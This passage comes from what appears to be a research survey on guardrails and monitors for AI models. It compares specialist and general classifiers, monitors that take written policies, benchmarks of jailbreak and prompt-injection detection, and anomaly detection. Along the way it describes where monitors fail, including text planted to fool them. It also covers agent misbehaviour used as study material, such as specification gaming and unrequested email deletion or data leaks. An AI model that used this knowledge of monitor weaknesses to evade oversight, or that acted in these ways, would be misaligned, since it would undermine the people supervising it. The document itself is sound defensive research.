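| Agent | 94.4 | 80.6 | 83.1 |
| Cyber | 83.7 | 80.6 | 81.4 |
| Harm | 78.6 | 73.1 | 78.3 |
| Non-violent | 81.5 | 82.6 | 82.8 |
| Social | 70.7 | 68.9 | 74.2 |

The agent specialist beat a single model 13 times as large by 11 points, so size can't explain its advantage. This looks like real interference. In the harm domain, the larger single model nearly matches the specialist, as one would expect if the small single model had too little capacity. The other three domains show little or no interference, and on social harms the large single model beats the small specialist by 3.5 points.

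The experiment doesn't show whether the agent specialist would keep its lead on transcripts from an unfamiliar source. The agent transcripts in GuardZoo come from a few sources that look nothing like ordinary chat, and neither held-out source contains agent transcripts.

Mo and colleagues also tested whether several generalists would do as well as several specialists. They trained five copies of the 0.6-billion-parameter model on all 15 categories with different random seeds, and trained a router to choose which copies to use. With a small router, using two generalists gave a slightly higher macro F1 than RouteGuard. With a 4-billion-parameter router, RouteGuard scored higher than the generalists, which gained little from the larger router. Specialization seems to help mainly when the router is good enough to make use of it.

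The choice of router also has a large effect. With the same five specialists, four conventional routers had micro F1 scores between 19 and 39 on the held-out sources, all below the single LlamaGuard 3. RouteGuard's router is a guardrail model fine-tuned on every domain, so it is effectively a general monitor. The experiment therefore supports using a capable generalist followed by small specialists that classify the harm. Isolating the effect of interference would require comparing the five specialists with a single 3-billion-parameter generalist behind the same router.

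### Adding one threat at a time

A modular system might still be easier to extend. Mo and colleagues tested this by introducing the five domains one at a time. For RouteGuard, they trained a new specialist at each step, froze the existing ones, and updated the router on a 20% sample of data from all the domains so far. They fine-tuned the single models on each new domain. The single models lost much of their ability to name violations, especially as measured by macro F1, while RouteGuard kept most of its ability.

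Neural networks often lose old skills when they train only on new data, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. At each step, RouteGuard's router also trained on a 20% sample of the old data, but the sequentially fine-tuned models did not. Giving them the same sample might have prevented much of the loss. The experiment shows that frozen specialists are a convenient way to avoid forgetting, but it doesn't show that a single model has to forget.

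### What existing products miss

Guardrail products with similar names cover different threats, so companies that buy them already have to choose among specialists. Fomin ran two of Meta's guardrails, LlamaGuard and PromptGuard 2, on the collection of malicious prompts used for the leave-one-dataset-out tests. Fomin also prompted Llama-3.1-8B to act as a judge, as a general alternative.

| Share caught | LlamaGuard | PromptGuard 2 | Llama as judge |
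|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 97.4% | 36.7% | 85.8% |
| Jailbreaks | 28.9% | 48.5% | 60.0% |
| Injections in outside text | 27.4% | 37.3% | 7.1% |
| Attempts to extract a password | 15.2% | 100.0% | 31.8% |
| **False-positive rate** | 3.0% | 0.4% | 4.4% |

The two products complement each other. If a company flagged whatever either one flagged, its catch rate would be at least the higher figure in each row, with a false-positive rate of at most 3.4%. The pair would beat the judge on three of the four threats, with fewer false alarms. On jailbreaks, the result would depend on how many of the same attacks both products catch. The judge's score for injections depends heavily on its instructions. Fomin tried four prompts in a separate test. They caught between 11% and 93% of injections, and the most sensitive one flagged 18.9% of harmless text.

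Neither Meta product accepts the tool definitions that agents use, so Fomin couldn't test them on injections in tool output. Specialist detectors can also perform poorly at the task they were built for. ProtectAI's dedicated injection detector caught 8% of injections in outside text, while Deepset's caught almost every attack but flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared six general models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with four dedicated guardrails on the same items, half of them harmful, drawn from existing benchmarks. All four guardrails had false-alarm rates below the general models' average of 32.9%. But LlamaGuard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm. The general models varied even more, which makes an unspecialized model of this size a risky choice. Llama-3.1-8B flagged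 85% of harmless items, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of harmful ones.

### Larger general models as judges

Stronger models make better judges. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, July 2025) introduced BELLS, a benchmark that compares commercial guardrails with general models. Six general models received a short instruction to answer 1 if a prompt was harmful and 0 if it was benign. The tests used 330 harmful prompts in 11 categories, over 4,000 jailbroken versions of harmful prompts, and 330 harmless prompts. The BELLS score gives a quarter of its weight to recall on direct requests, a quarter to recall on jailbreaks, and half to avoiding false positives, so a system that flags nothing scores 0.5.

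| System | Direct requests caught | Jailbreaks caught | False-positive rate | BELLS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
| Grok 2 | 84.0% | 89.0% | 7.2% | 0.896 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% | 0.890 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80.7% | 82.7% | 11.5% | 0.851 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 76.4% | 60.5% | 0.7% | 0.839 |
| Mistral Large | 87.0% | 64.4% | 10.6% | 0.825 |
| NeMo (NVIDIA) | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
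| Lakera Guard | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
| LLM Guard (ProtectAI) | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.700 |
| LangKit (WhyLabs) | 23.6% | 54.9% | 6.3% | 0.665 |
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% | 0.646 |

(The original table seems to have the headings of its two recall columns swapped, since the figures under "adversarial" match the paper's separate results for direct requests. The table above corrects this.)

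All six general models outscored all five products. The best product, NeMo, was itself an older general model, GPT-3.5, prompted with elaborate instructions. Mariaccia and colleagues also ran LlamaGuard 4 on the direct requests. It caught 70% of those about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, while all six general models caught 100%.

LLM Guard and Prompt Guard are built to detect jailbreaks, which mostly explains their near-zero recall on plainly worded requests. On jailbreaks alone, LLM Guard beat DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Large. However, the scoring also favors the products because it ignores harmless questions in jailbreak wording, so a product could flag every such prompt without losing a point. GPT-4 helped to label the data, which may have favored it.

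Later work supports the finding only in part. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems from 17 developers, including newer guardrails and general models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On ordinary harmful requests, the specialists had caught up with the general models. Qwen3Guard-8B detected 94.9% with no false positives, and the best general model, gpt-oss-120b, detected 93.5% with a false positive rate of 0.3%. The test set excludes borderline requests, so these scores are probably higher than a company would see in use.

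General models kept their advantage on jailbreaks. Waibl and colleagues counted a harmless request in jailbreak wording as harmless. The median specialist flagged 50.4% of such prompts, compared with 14.2% for the median general model. Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of harmful jailbreaks but flagged 81.9% of the harmless ones. This result depends on how harmless is defined, because a company that wants to block every jailbreak attempt, whatever the request inside it, would count most of those flags as correct.

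Two specialist models were the best at detecting prompt injection. PIGuard caught 92.1% of injections at a false-positive rate of 0.3%, while no general model caught more than 69.2%. The general models had instructions to look for harm rather than injections, so a better prompt might narrow the gap.

### One guardrail for chat and agents

The case for specialists is strongest for agents, whose transcripts look least like the chats that most guardrails are trained on. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tried to cover both chats and agent transcripts with one model. They started from Qwen3Guard-0.6B, which is also the base model for RouteGuard's specialists.

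Pham and colleagues show the model the same safety problem in several formats. For example, a leak of protected data could appear as a user's request, a tool call in an agent's transcript, or a message between two agents. They took 1,000 cases from public chat datasets and used a language model to turn them into longer conversations, agent transcripts and multi-agent transcripts, for a total of 8,482 examples. The agent transcripts include nearly equal numbers of safe and unsafe versions, so the model can't infer the label from the format.

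Training minimizes the sum of three losses. The ordinary classification loss rewards the correct label. A contrastive loss pulls together the model's internal representations of examples that share a case and a label, and pushes them away from other examples. For a representation z_i, with P the set of other examples that share its case and label, this loss is

−(1/|P|) Σ_{p in P} log [ exp(z_i · z_p / τ) / Σ_a exp(z_i · z_a / τ) ]

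where a runs over the examples available for comparison and τ = 0.07 controls how sharply the loss separates them. It is low when the representation of a leak in a chat lies close to that of the same leak in a tool call.

The remaining loss discourages unjustified confidence. Let c be the model's confidence in its verdict on one format, and r the average probability it gives to the correct label on the same case in other formats. The penalty is

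0.2 × max(0, c − r − 0.05)² + 0.1 × max(0, r − c − 0.05)²

If the model is 95% confident about the tool call but assigns the correct label an average probability of only 60% elsewhere, the penalty is 0.2 × 0.30² = 0.018. If the two percentages are reversed, the penalty is halved, because overconfidence is the more dangerous error in a guardrail.

The tests used three benchmarks whose formats did not appear in the training data. ATBench contains long agent transcripts, laid out differently from those in training. In PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench, each example comes with a written policy, and the model must judge whether the behavior violates it. The table gives F1 scores and their average.

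| Guardrail | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B, before training | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 | 23.6 |
| UniGuard-0.6B | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 | 68.7 |
| AgentDoG-4B (agent specialist) | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 | 65.9 |
| PolicyGuard-4B (policy specialist) | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 | 55.5 |
| DynaGuard-4B (policy specialist) | 60.5 | 59.3 | 75.5 | 65.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.9 | 63.0 | 75.3 | 66.7 |
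| GPT-5.2 | 66.5 | 81.8 | 76.9 | 75.1 |

UniGuard had a higher average score than any single specialist, with less than a sixth of the parameters. But on each benchmark, at least one specialist beat it. A router that chose the best specialist for each benchmark would average 78.1, ahead of UniGuard and GPT-5.2. That figure overstates the specialists' performance, because PolicyGuard and DynaGuard lead only on benchmarks that their own developers built.

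Most of the improvement came from the data. Training with classification loss alone raised the average from 23.6 to 55.7, and adding the contrastive loss brought it to 69.2. The confidence penalty barely changed F1 but made the scores more usable. Pham and colleagues set a threshold meant to let the model decide at least 80% of cases and send the rest to a reviewer. On the new benchmarks, the model decided 73% to 78% of cases with the penalty and only 34% to 42% without it.

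UniGuard's results suggest that training on agent transcripts interferes little with classifying chat. After that training, its F1 on eight tests of ordinary prompts and replies fell by an average of only 0.35 points. Versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters averaged just half a point more than the small one on the new formats. If agent and chat data competed for limited capacity, the small model should have lost more on chat and the large ones should have gained more on the new formats. However, UniGuard only has to separate safe from unsafe, while RouteGuard's single models had to name 15 categories, so interference may mainly affect naming the category.

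Pham and colleagues tested new formats and policies rather than new kinds of harm, and all their agent transcripts were synthetic. The results provide little evidence about how UniGuard would handle a threat missing from its 1,000 cases.

### Latency, retraining and changes of policy

Specialists are usually faster. In Waibl and colleagues' tests of content moderation, the median specialist was about five times as fast as the median general model. For example, Qwen3Guard-8B, a specialist, took 0.19 seconds per prompt, while gpt-oss-120b, a general model, took 0.72. The difference would matter for an agent that waits for approval before every command, but not for an overnight review of transcripts.

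Prices depend more on how a company runs the model. Checking a million prompts with Qwen3Guard-8B on a rented chip cost about $129 when the chip handled them one at a time, but about $4 in batches. Checking the same prompts with gpt-oss-120b cost $64. For a million replies, GPT-5.2 cost about $950, compared with $86 for Qwen3Guard without batching.

RouteGuard uses more computation than a single model the size of its router, because the router processes every conversation and the specialists add to that. But its middle version roughly matches the single 8-billion-parameter model on familiar sources, with a router half the size. Since most traffic is harmless and should stop at the router, that version would need about half the computation of the single model.

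A more radical way to save computation is to read a general model's activations instead of training a separate guardrail model. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) describes a detector that does this. It outperformed LlamaGuard 3 and Qwen3Guard, even when it read the activations of the same models they were fine-tuned from, and it took less computation to train and run.

How much retraining is needed depends on what has changed. If a company wants to detect a new threat, RouteGuard needs a new 0.6-billion-parameter specialist and an updated router, while a single model needs another round of training on old and new data together. If the company redefines hate speech, it has to relabel examples under either design. With RouteGuard, it can then retrain the social specialist and leave the other four unchanged, but it may have to retrain the router too, because the router controls which posts reach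 that specialist.

An off-the-shelf guardrail adapts poorly to a new set of rules. Qwen3Guard-8B had a macro F1 of 26.6 on GuardZoo's categories before Mo and colleagues fine-tuned it, and 70.5 afterward. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), specialized guardrails tested on custom criteria, including harm to a company's brand, did worse on average than Qwen2.5 7B, a general model of similar size with a basic prompt. Training a guardrail on written policies helps, but perhaps only with policies similar to those it was trained on. When Pham and colleagues added examples built from PolicyGuardBench's training set to UniGuard's training data, its score on that benchmark rose from 64.8 to 70.3, but its score on DynaBench, which uses other policies, rose by only 0.4.

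## Can one monitor be told in its prompt what to look for?

A guardrail trained on one set of rules usually adapts poorly to another. Some builders therefore include a written definition of misbehavior with each transcript, and the monitor classifies the transcript by that definition. The same model can then apply different companies' rules to different transcripts.

For example, the monitor should flag the email agent's deletions under a definition that covers any action the user did not request, but not under one that covers only help with cyberattacks. Because the definition is part of the input, the d/2 limit on conflicting labels no longer applies.

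### From fixed categories to written policies

Meta's LlamaGuard, from 2023, was an early version of this design, a language model fine-tuned on several harm criteria. Martin and Roger note that it could also apply criteria absent from its training. However, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* that users can exempt a category but have to retrain the model to change the structure of the list of categories.

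OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two open-weight models that have no fixed list of what to look for. OpenAI trained them to label content by reasoning from whatever policy a developer supplies. The developer can read the chain of thought to see how the model applied the policy, and can set how much the model reasons. According to TechInformed, the models beat the larger general model gpt-5-thinking on OpenAI's internal test of accuracy across several policies. OpenAI recommends them for nuanced subjects, for risks with too few examples to train a good classifier, and for uses where a clear explanation matters more than speed.

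With such a model, a developer can adopt someone else's rules by copying text. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced safety policies for teenage users, formatted as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard.

### Training on one definition and testing on another

In a May 2026 paper, Martin and Roger tested whether training a model to apply some definitions makes it better at applying others. They used five datasets, each with its own written question or definition.

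| Dataset | Size | What the model has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber harm | 50,000 synthetic conversations | Is the user seeking help with a cyberattack or similar harm? |
| Chemical harm | 50,000 synthetic conversations | Is the user seeking help with chemical weapons? |
| ControlArena | 4,000 agent transcripts | Did the agent take a dangerous action that nobody requested? |
| Covert Reasoning | 1,500 reasoning traces | Was the model secretly solving a math problem while answering a biology question? |
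| IMDB | 25,000 film reviews | Is the review positive? |

In training, the model reads a definition and a transcript and answers with one token, 1 or 0. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct digit. No other token counts toward the loss, so the model gets no practice at writing explanations. Martin and Roger trained Qwen3 models with 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters this way, adjusting a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged.

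The main test used agent transcripts from two ControlArena environments not used in training. Martin and Roger trained one model on transcripts from two other ControlArena environments and another only on cyber harm. Training on cyber harm improved AUROC over the untrained model by 75% as much as training on agent transcripts did. For example, if the untrained model's AUROC were 0.80 and training on agent transcripts raised it to 0.92, training on cyber harm would raise it to 0.89.

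The cyber dataset was more than ten times the size of the agent dataset, which may have helped. But the chemical dataset was just as large and transferred less, so similarity between the tasks also mattered. Surprisingly, training on film reviews improved detection of covert reasoning. Martin and Roger attribute this partly to the untrained model's very poor calibration on that test. Some of the benefit of training may therefore come from practice at giving one-token verdicts, whatever the subject.

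Data from a neighboring task also helped when the model had examples of the target task. Martin and Roger added growing amounts of cyber data to the agent data, each with its own definition. The 8-billion-parameter model was still improving on agent transcripts and covert reasoning when cyber examples outnumbered agent examples 14 to 1. But the experiment had about 3,000 agent examples, far more than the 52 real cases that Anthropic collected for auto mode.

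The improvement remained when the researchers paraphrased the definition or asked for "yes" and "no" instead of 1 and 0. It also extended to tasks that require writing. Training the 8-billion-parameter model only on one-token cyber verdicts raised its AUROC from 0.84 to 0.94 on tasks where it reasoned before giving a score. Its summaries of agents' transcripts mentioned the dangerous actions no more often than before training, but more often described them as suspicious.

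Martin and Roger also found a way to train without human labels. The model reasons about each transcript and labels it, then trains on those labels as one-token answers, and repeats. After five rounds, its performance approached that of a model trained on the true labels. A company with a definition and unlabeled transcripts might be able to improve its monitor this way, although Martin and Roger tried it only on agent transcripts where reasoning already worked much better than one-token answers.

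A monitor that follows instructions in its prompt can also follow instructions that an attacker puts in the transcript. Untrained models are very vulnerable to text designed to fool the monitor. Martin and Roger added such text to users' messages in the cyber training data, and the trained model then resisted similar text in an agent's messages. The size of the benefit depended on the learning rate, and some models trained without these examples were almost as robust.

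### Overflowing and sticking

Training a model on one definition can also teach it to ignore the definition. Martin and Roger describe two forms of this failure.

In a failure called overflowing, a model applies a broader rule than its prompt states. In one experiment, a model was trained on cyber harm with the question "Is this a cyber attack?" and then given conversations about chemical weapons and misinformation. The correct answer was no, but the model began to answer yes. This happened because all the harmful conversations in its training data were about cyber harm, so a rule that flags any harm would have produced the same labels as a rule that flags only cyber harm.

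Sticking is when the model keeps answering the old question after the prompt has changed. Martin and Roger gave the trained model more cyber conversations but asked, "Is the user French?" It still said yes to harmful requests, although it had answered the new question correctly before training. The question was the same in every training example, so the model could get every answer right by attending only to the conversation. Fomin's datasets contain similar shortcuts, but here the model learns to ignore the question, which it needs once the prompt changes.

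Sticking occurs when new transcripts closely resemble the training data. Martin and Roger saw no sign of it when they moved from cyber conversations to agent transcripts, which look quite different. But a company that revises its policy usually has the same kind of traffic as before, so sticking is most likely after a policy change, which is when written definitions are supposed to help.

After training, a model can follow ordinary instructions as well as before and still ignore a new question about familiar transcripts, so standard tests may not reveal the problem. A model trained on cyber harm scored 0.856 on IFEval, a benchmark of instruction following, compared with 0.854 before training.

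Both failures largely disappeared when Martin and Roger trained the model on general instructions after the classification training. This probably restores the model's reliance on the prompt, because the request changes from one example to the next and a response that ignores it is wrong. Performance on the original classification task fell only slightly.

The order of training matters because the loss is an average over tokens. Martin and Roger used 3,000 classification examples, which contribute one token each, and 200,000 instruction examples, whose responses average about 4,000 tokens. If the two datasets are shuffled together, the 3,000 classification tokens have almost no influence among 800 million instruction tokens. Training on classification first avoids this, and the gains survived the much longer instruction training that followed, especially in the largest model. Multiplying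 the classification loss by 125 in a shuffled dataset also helped.

The instruction responses came from the same Qwen3 model that the researchers were training, so this second stage didn't teach it a new style. Responses from another model might erase more of what the classifier had learned.

Overflowing and useful transfer may also have a common cause. A model that has learned a general notion of harm from cyber data will be better at spotting dangerous agents, but it will also flag chemical weapons when told to flag only cyber harm. If they do share a cause, instruction training might reduce both. Martin and Roger show that the gain from training on agent transcripts persists after instruction training, but they don't test whether the 75% gain from training on cyber harm does too.

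### When the prompt contains no definition

AutoMonitor-Bench, which Yang and colleagues released in January 2026, shows how prompted monitors perform without a definition. Its prompts ask for a "safety and integrity audit" and a verdict on whether the response contains misbehavior, but don't explain what misbehavior is. The benchmark has 3,010 test cases in 1,505 pairs, one response with misbehavior and one without:

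- **Safety and permission violations (1,172 cases)** are harmful answers and insecure code.
- **Sycophancy and bias (962)** covers answers that follow a misleading cue, such as "I'm certain that the answer is D." The researchers kept a case only if the same model had answered correctly without the cue.
- **Specification gaming (876)** covers responses that exploit a loophole. In one setup, the system trusts the model's own report of whether its code passed the tests.

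Yang and colleagues tested 22 models as monitors, 12 proprietary and 10 open. Models that missed less misbehavior tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two rates. The balance between misses and false alarms also varied by type of misbehavior, as the table shows for four monitors. Each cell gives the share of misbehavior missed, then the share of harmless responses flagged.

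| Monitor | Safety and permissions | Sycophancy and bias | Specification gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 49% / 29% | 29% / 25% | 18% / 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1% / 47% | 33% / 21% | 10% / 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% / 40% | 24% / 18% | 21% / 55% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14% / 52% | 49% / 14% | 38% / 47% |

Across the 22 models, safety violations were the easiest to catch, but monitors also flagged many harmless responses in that category. They missed many cases of sycophancy but raised few false alarms. A sycophantic answer to a physics problem can look like an ordinary solution, and a monitor that can't solve the problem may not detect the error.

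These false alarm rates are too high for any real use, but they probably overstate the rates a company would see. The harmless responses answer the same requests as the bad ones, including the requests with misleading cues, so they are much harder to judge than everyday traffic. Some of the labels are also debatable. For harmful questions, the researchers took pairs of answers from an older dataset and used people's preferences to decide which was benign. The preferred answer may only be the less harmful of the two. Flagging it counts as an error on the benchmark but could be right under a reasonable policy, and a prompt without a definition doesn't specify which rule applies.

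The published version of the paper, from July 2026, compares different prompts. Requiring the monitor to quote evidence cut Gemini's misses from 15% to 7% but raised its false alarms from 36% to 58%. Giving GPT-4o-mini a few labeled examples halved its misses, from 36% to 18%, but raised its false alarms from 32% to 48%. Yang and colleagues conclude that changing the prompt mostly trades one error for the other. Qwen3-14B was an exception, since the evidence prompt reduced both its misses, from 30% to 20%, and its false alarms, from 39% to 36%.

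### Does training on easy misbehavior help with subtler kinds?

Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 153,581 examples of misbehavior and benign behavior. The training set included safety violations and sycophancy, which are fairly easy to generate in bulk, but no specification gaming. The last column below is balanced accuracy, calculated from the paper's figures.

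| Test | In training? | Missed, before and after | False alarms, before and after | Balanced accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Yes | 59%, 0% | 29%, 2% | 56%, 99% |
| Harmful answers | Yes | 17%, 12% | 51%, 17% | 66%, 86% |
| Sycophancy, questions | Yes | 54%, 17% | 5%, 16% | 71%, 84% |
| Sycophancy, reasoning | Yes | 62%, 17% | 6%, 25% | 66%, 79% |
| Specification gaming, code | No | 49%, 70% | 35%, 7% | 58%, 62% |
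| Specification gaming, questions | No | 33%, 35% | 11%, 2% | 78%, 82% |

The paper emphasizes that the trained model missed more specification gaming in code than the original. But the trained model raised far fewer false alarms, and its balanced accuracy rose slightly on both gaming tests. The results were similar with an 8-billion-parameter model. Training seems to have made the monitor less willing to flag unfamiliar cases without making it worse at distinguishing misbehavior from acceptable behavior. Because the monitors gave only yes-or-no verdicts, the experiment can't show which monitor would catch more misbehavior at the same false-positive rate. The improvement on unfamiliar misbehavior was small compared with the gain on familiar kinds.

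Training on a single kind of misbehavior was riskier. A model trained only on insecure code scored nearly perfectly on that task but missed 86% of the gaming in code. A model trained only on sycophantic answers to questions missed 21% of the insecure code and at most 7% of the misbehavior on every other test. But it also flagged 64% to 93% of the harmless responses on each test.

Martin and Roger's results are more encouraging, which two differences between the studies may explain. They measured AUROC, which doesn't change if a monitor simply becomes more likely to flag everything. They also gave the model a new definition for each new task, whereas Yang and colleagues never told the monitor what specification gaming was. Training a monitor on the AutoMonitor-Bench data with a definition for each kind of misbehavior would separate these explanations, but no one has done this.

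### Image guardrails under five policies

In March 2026, Piao and colleagues published a more direct test of whether a trained guardrail follows the policy in its prompt. They took harmful images from an existing benchmark and had an image editor change only the offending part, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. This gave 62 pairs of nearly identical images. Human annotators labeled every image under five policies. Policy 1 allows almost everything, policies 3 and 4 reflect common social norms, and policy 5 forbids even a kiss.

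The researchers trained each copy of a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model under one of five policies and scored it under all five, with the relevant policy in the prompt. Scores are F1, except under policy 1, where every image is safe and the score is accuracy.

| Training | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 21 | 37 | 71 | 70 |
| Fine-tuning on policy 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
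| Fine-tuning on policy 4 | 63 | 15 | 41 | 74 | 58 |
| Fine-tuning on policy 5 | 41 | 19 | 41 | 73 | 84 |
| Reinforcement learning on policy 5 | 42 | 18 | 38 | 72 | 73 |

The model trained on policy 1 called every image safe, whatever the prompt. This result is the most dramatic but the least informative, because none of the training examples were unsafe under that policy. The other rows show a milder version of the problem. Fine-tuning on policy 4 lowered the score on policy 5 by 12 points. Fine-tuning on policy 5 raised the score on that policy by 14 points, lowered it on policy 1 by 7, and made little difference on the others. With so few images, differences of two or three points mean little.

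Existing products provide stronger evidence. QwenGuard-7B, a guardrail that its developers fine-tuned under a single policy, scored 85 on the benchmark that came with its training data, and an untrained general model scored 57. On the five-policy test, QwenGuard-7B scored 33 and the general model scored 49. When a policy explicitly allowed historical displays of firearms, QwenGuard-7B still flagged a revolver in a museum. In an extreme case of sticking, it was asked how many cars were approaching in a street scene and told to answer with only a letter, but it produced a safety assessment of the street.

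Piao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning caused less damage than fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and is rewarded when its verdict is correct under the policy in the prompt. Fine-tuning trains it to reproduce answers written in advance. A model trained by reinforcement learning on QwenGuard's training data scored 72 on QwenGuard's home benchmark and kept its general abilities. On the five-policy test, however, it scored 46, slightly below the untrained model. Adding edited image pairs to its training raised this to 49, about the same as the untrained model. Reinforcement learning avoided most of the harm from specialization but didn't make the model noticeably better at following a new policy.

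### How much the wording matters

The wording of the prompt alone can greatly change a monitor's results. Fomin found this when testing four prompts that asked Llama-3.1-8B to judge whether outside text contained injections, using 10,054 examples from three datasets of injections and three of harmless text.

| Prompt | Injections caught | Harmless text flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Basic instruction | 11.0% | 1.4% |
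| Names indirect injection as a threat | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Includes three examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Assigns the role of a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

Naming the threat more than doubled the number of attacks caught and also reduced false alarms, so it gave the judge information it had lacked. Casting the judge as a security analyst caught the most attacks but at a much higher false-positive rate, so at least part of that gain came from flagging more inputs overall. With this prompt, the judge flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one dataset. A company might have concluded that prompted monitors can't detect injections if it had tested only the basic prompt, or that the problem was solved if it had looked only at the share of attacks caught with the security-analyst prompt.

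A fifth prompt asked the judge to reason step by step. The judge ran out of space before reaching a verdict, so Fomin could not score this prompt.

Fomin's probe caught 68.2% of the injections while flagging 3.4% of harmless text, far more than the judge with three examples caught at nearly the same false-positive rate. But Llama-3.1-8B is a small, old model, and much larger prompted models have done well at detecting lies. Fomin also notes that each prompt gives the judge a single fixed operating point, but that is because the judge is asked for a plain verdict. Martin and Roger's method uses the probability of the token 1 as a score, so a builder can choose any threshold.

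### What a written definition leaves unsolved

A definition in the prompt resolves conflicting labels only if the monitor uses it. The best check is to run the same transcripts under several definitions and count how often the verdict changes when it should, as Piao and colleagues did with images. An accuracy test with one definition can't detect a monitor that ignores the prompt, because that monitor will still score well.

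Prompting a general model without further training avoids the shortcuts that a classifier learns from a benchmark, but fine-tuning can bring them back. Adding definitions to the training data doesn't prevent this if each dataset always has the same definition, because the monitor can recognize the dataset and ignore the definition. HIPPO's developers left definitions out of their hate speech questions because of this risk. A builder could instead pair each transcript with several definitions that call for different answers, so that the transcript alone no longer predicts the label. This applies the idea behind Kale and Vishwanath's clean twins to the prompt.

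A builder also has to set the monitor's threshold on harmless transcripts, and repeat this whenever the definition of misbehavior changes. A policy can state that unrequested deletions count as misbehavior, but no wording reliably produces a false-positive rate of 1%. Instructions to be cautious or to look hard for evidence shift the rate, but by amounts that vary from model to model.

The hardest remaining problem is that many policies are vague. Policy 1 in the image study permits all speech except where it violates "other policies", such as those on incitement. The annotators labeled every image safe under Policy 1, but the untrained model flagged more than half of them. Some of those errors may come from the exception, since the model could not know what the other policies contained.

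The cyber policy that Martin and Roger used to generate their data has a similar gap. It blocks "Give me hacking tools" and allows "What tools do security professionals use?", although both questions could come from the same person with the same aim. Its guidance for uncertain cases is to "Err toward caution but assume good faith for ambiguous educational requests", which two careful reviewers could apply in opposite ways. Martin and Roger also instructed the model to avoid gray areas when generating the conversations. The 75% figure therefore comes from training on clear cases, and it is unknown how well a monitor trained this way would handle disputed ones.

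Builders can make a policy more precise by adding rules and examples, but only for situations they have thought of. For other situations they need a general principle, such as auto mode's rule that whatever an agent does on its own initiative is unauthorized. The more general the principle, the more the verdict depends on the monitor's judgment. With a prompt as open as the one in AutoMonitor-Bench, the verdict depends almost entirely on that judgment.

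## Can a detector of unusual behavior replace a list of misbehaviors?

A prompted monitor needs a definition of misbehavior, and a trained classifier needs examples of it. An anomaly detector needs neither because it is fitted only to normal behavior. This makes it the most general design, since it could in principle catch misbehavior that nobody has thought of.

### Measuring how unusual a case is

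A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance. It gives the distance of a case from the average normal case, adjusted for how much each feature usually varies and which features vary together. Let x be the list of features of a case, μ the average over normal cases, and Σ their covariance matrix. The distance is

√( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

Suppose a company describes each session of its email assistant by two numbers, the emails the agent opens and the commands it issues. In normal sessions, the agent opens 50 emails and issues 60 commands on average. Both numbers have a standard deviation of 10, so their variances are 100. They tend to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8, so their covariance is 80. If a session differs from the two averages by a and b, the squared distance works out to

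(100a² − 160ab + 100b²) / 3600

| Session | Emails opened | Commands issued | a | b | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long but ordinary | 70 | 80 | +20 | +20 | 2.1 |
| Few emails opened, many commands | 30 | 80 | −20 | +20 | 6.3 |

Both sessions are two standard deviations from the average on each feature. Overall, the second is three times as far from the average as the first, because an agent that opens few emails normally issues few commands. An agent that deletes four hundred emails without opening them would be even further away.

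The distance measures how rare a session is, not how harmful. A purge that the user requested scores the same as one the agent chose to make. A session in which the agent opens 50 emails and issues 60 commands has a distance of zero, even if one of those commands sends a customer list to a competitor. Better features might separate these cases, but the builder can't choose them without some idea of what misbehavior looks like.

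Security engineers know both errors well. Campos (2026) notes in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* that methods fitted to normal traffic tend to raise false alarms over rare but harmless behavior. They can also learn to treat attacks as normal. If the email assistant had been leaking customer lists since the company began recording sessions, the detector would treat the leaks as routine.

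### Language models with a known quirk

In 2022, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed looking for anomalies in a model's internal computations, an approach called mechanistic anomaly detection. The hope is that a model that reaches an answer in an unusual way will have unusual activations, even when nobody can check the answer.

To test this, researchers need models whose hidden misbehavior they already know. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions with two possible answers. The resulting "quirky" models answer correctly if the prompt contains the name Alice but follow a faulty rule if it contains the name Bob. In the addition set, for example, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so the model should call 23 + 45 = 78 false for Alice and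 true for Bob.

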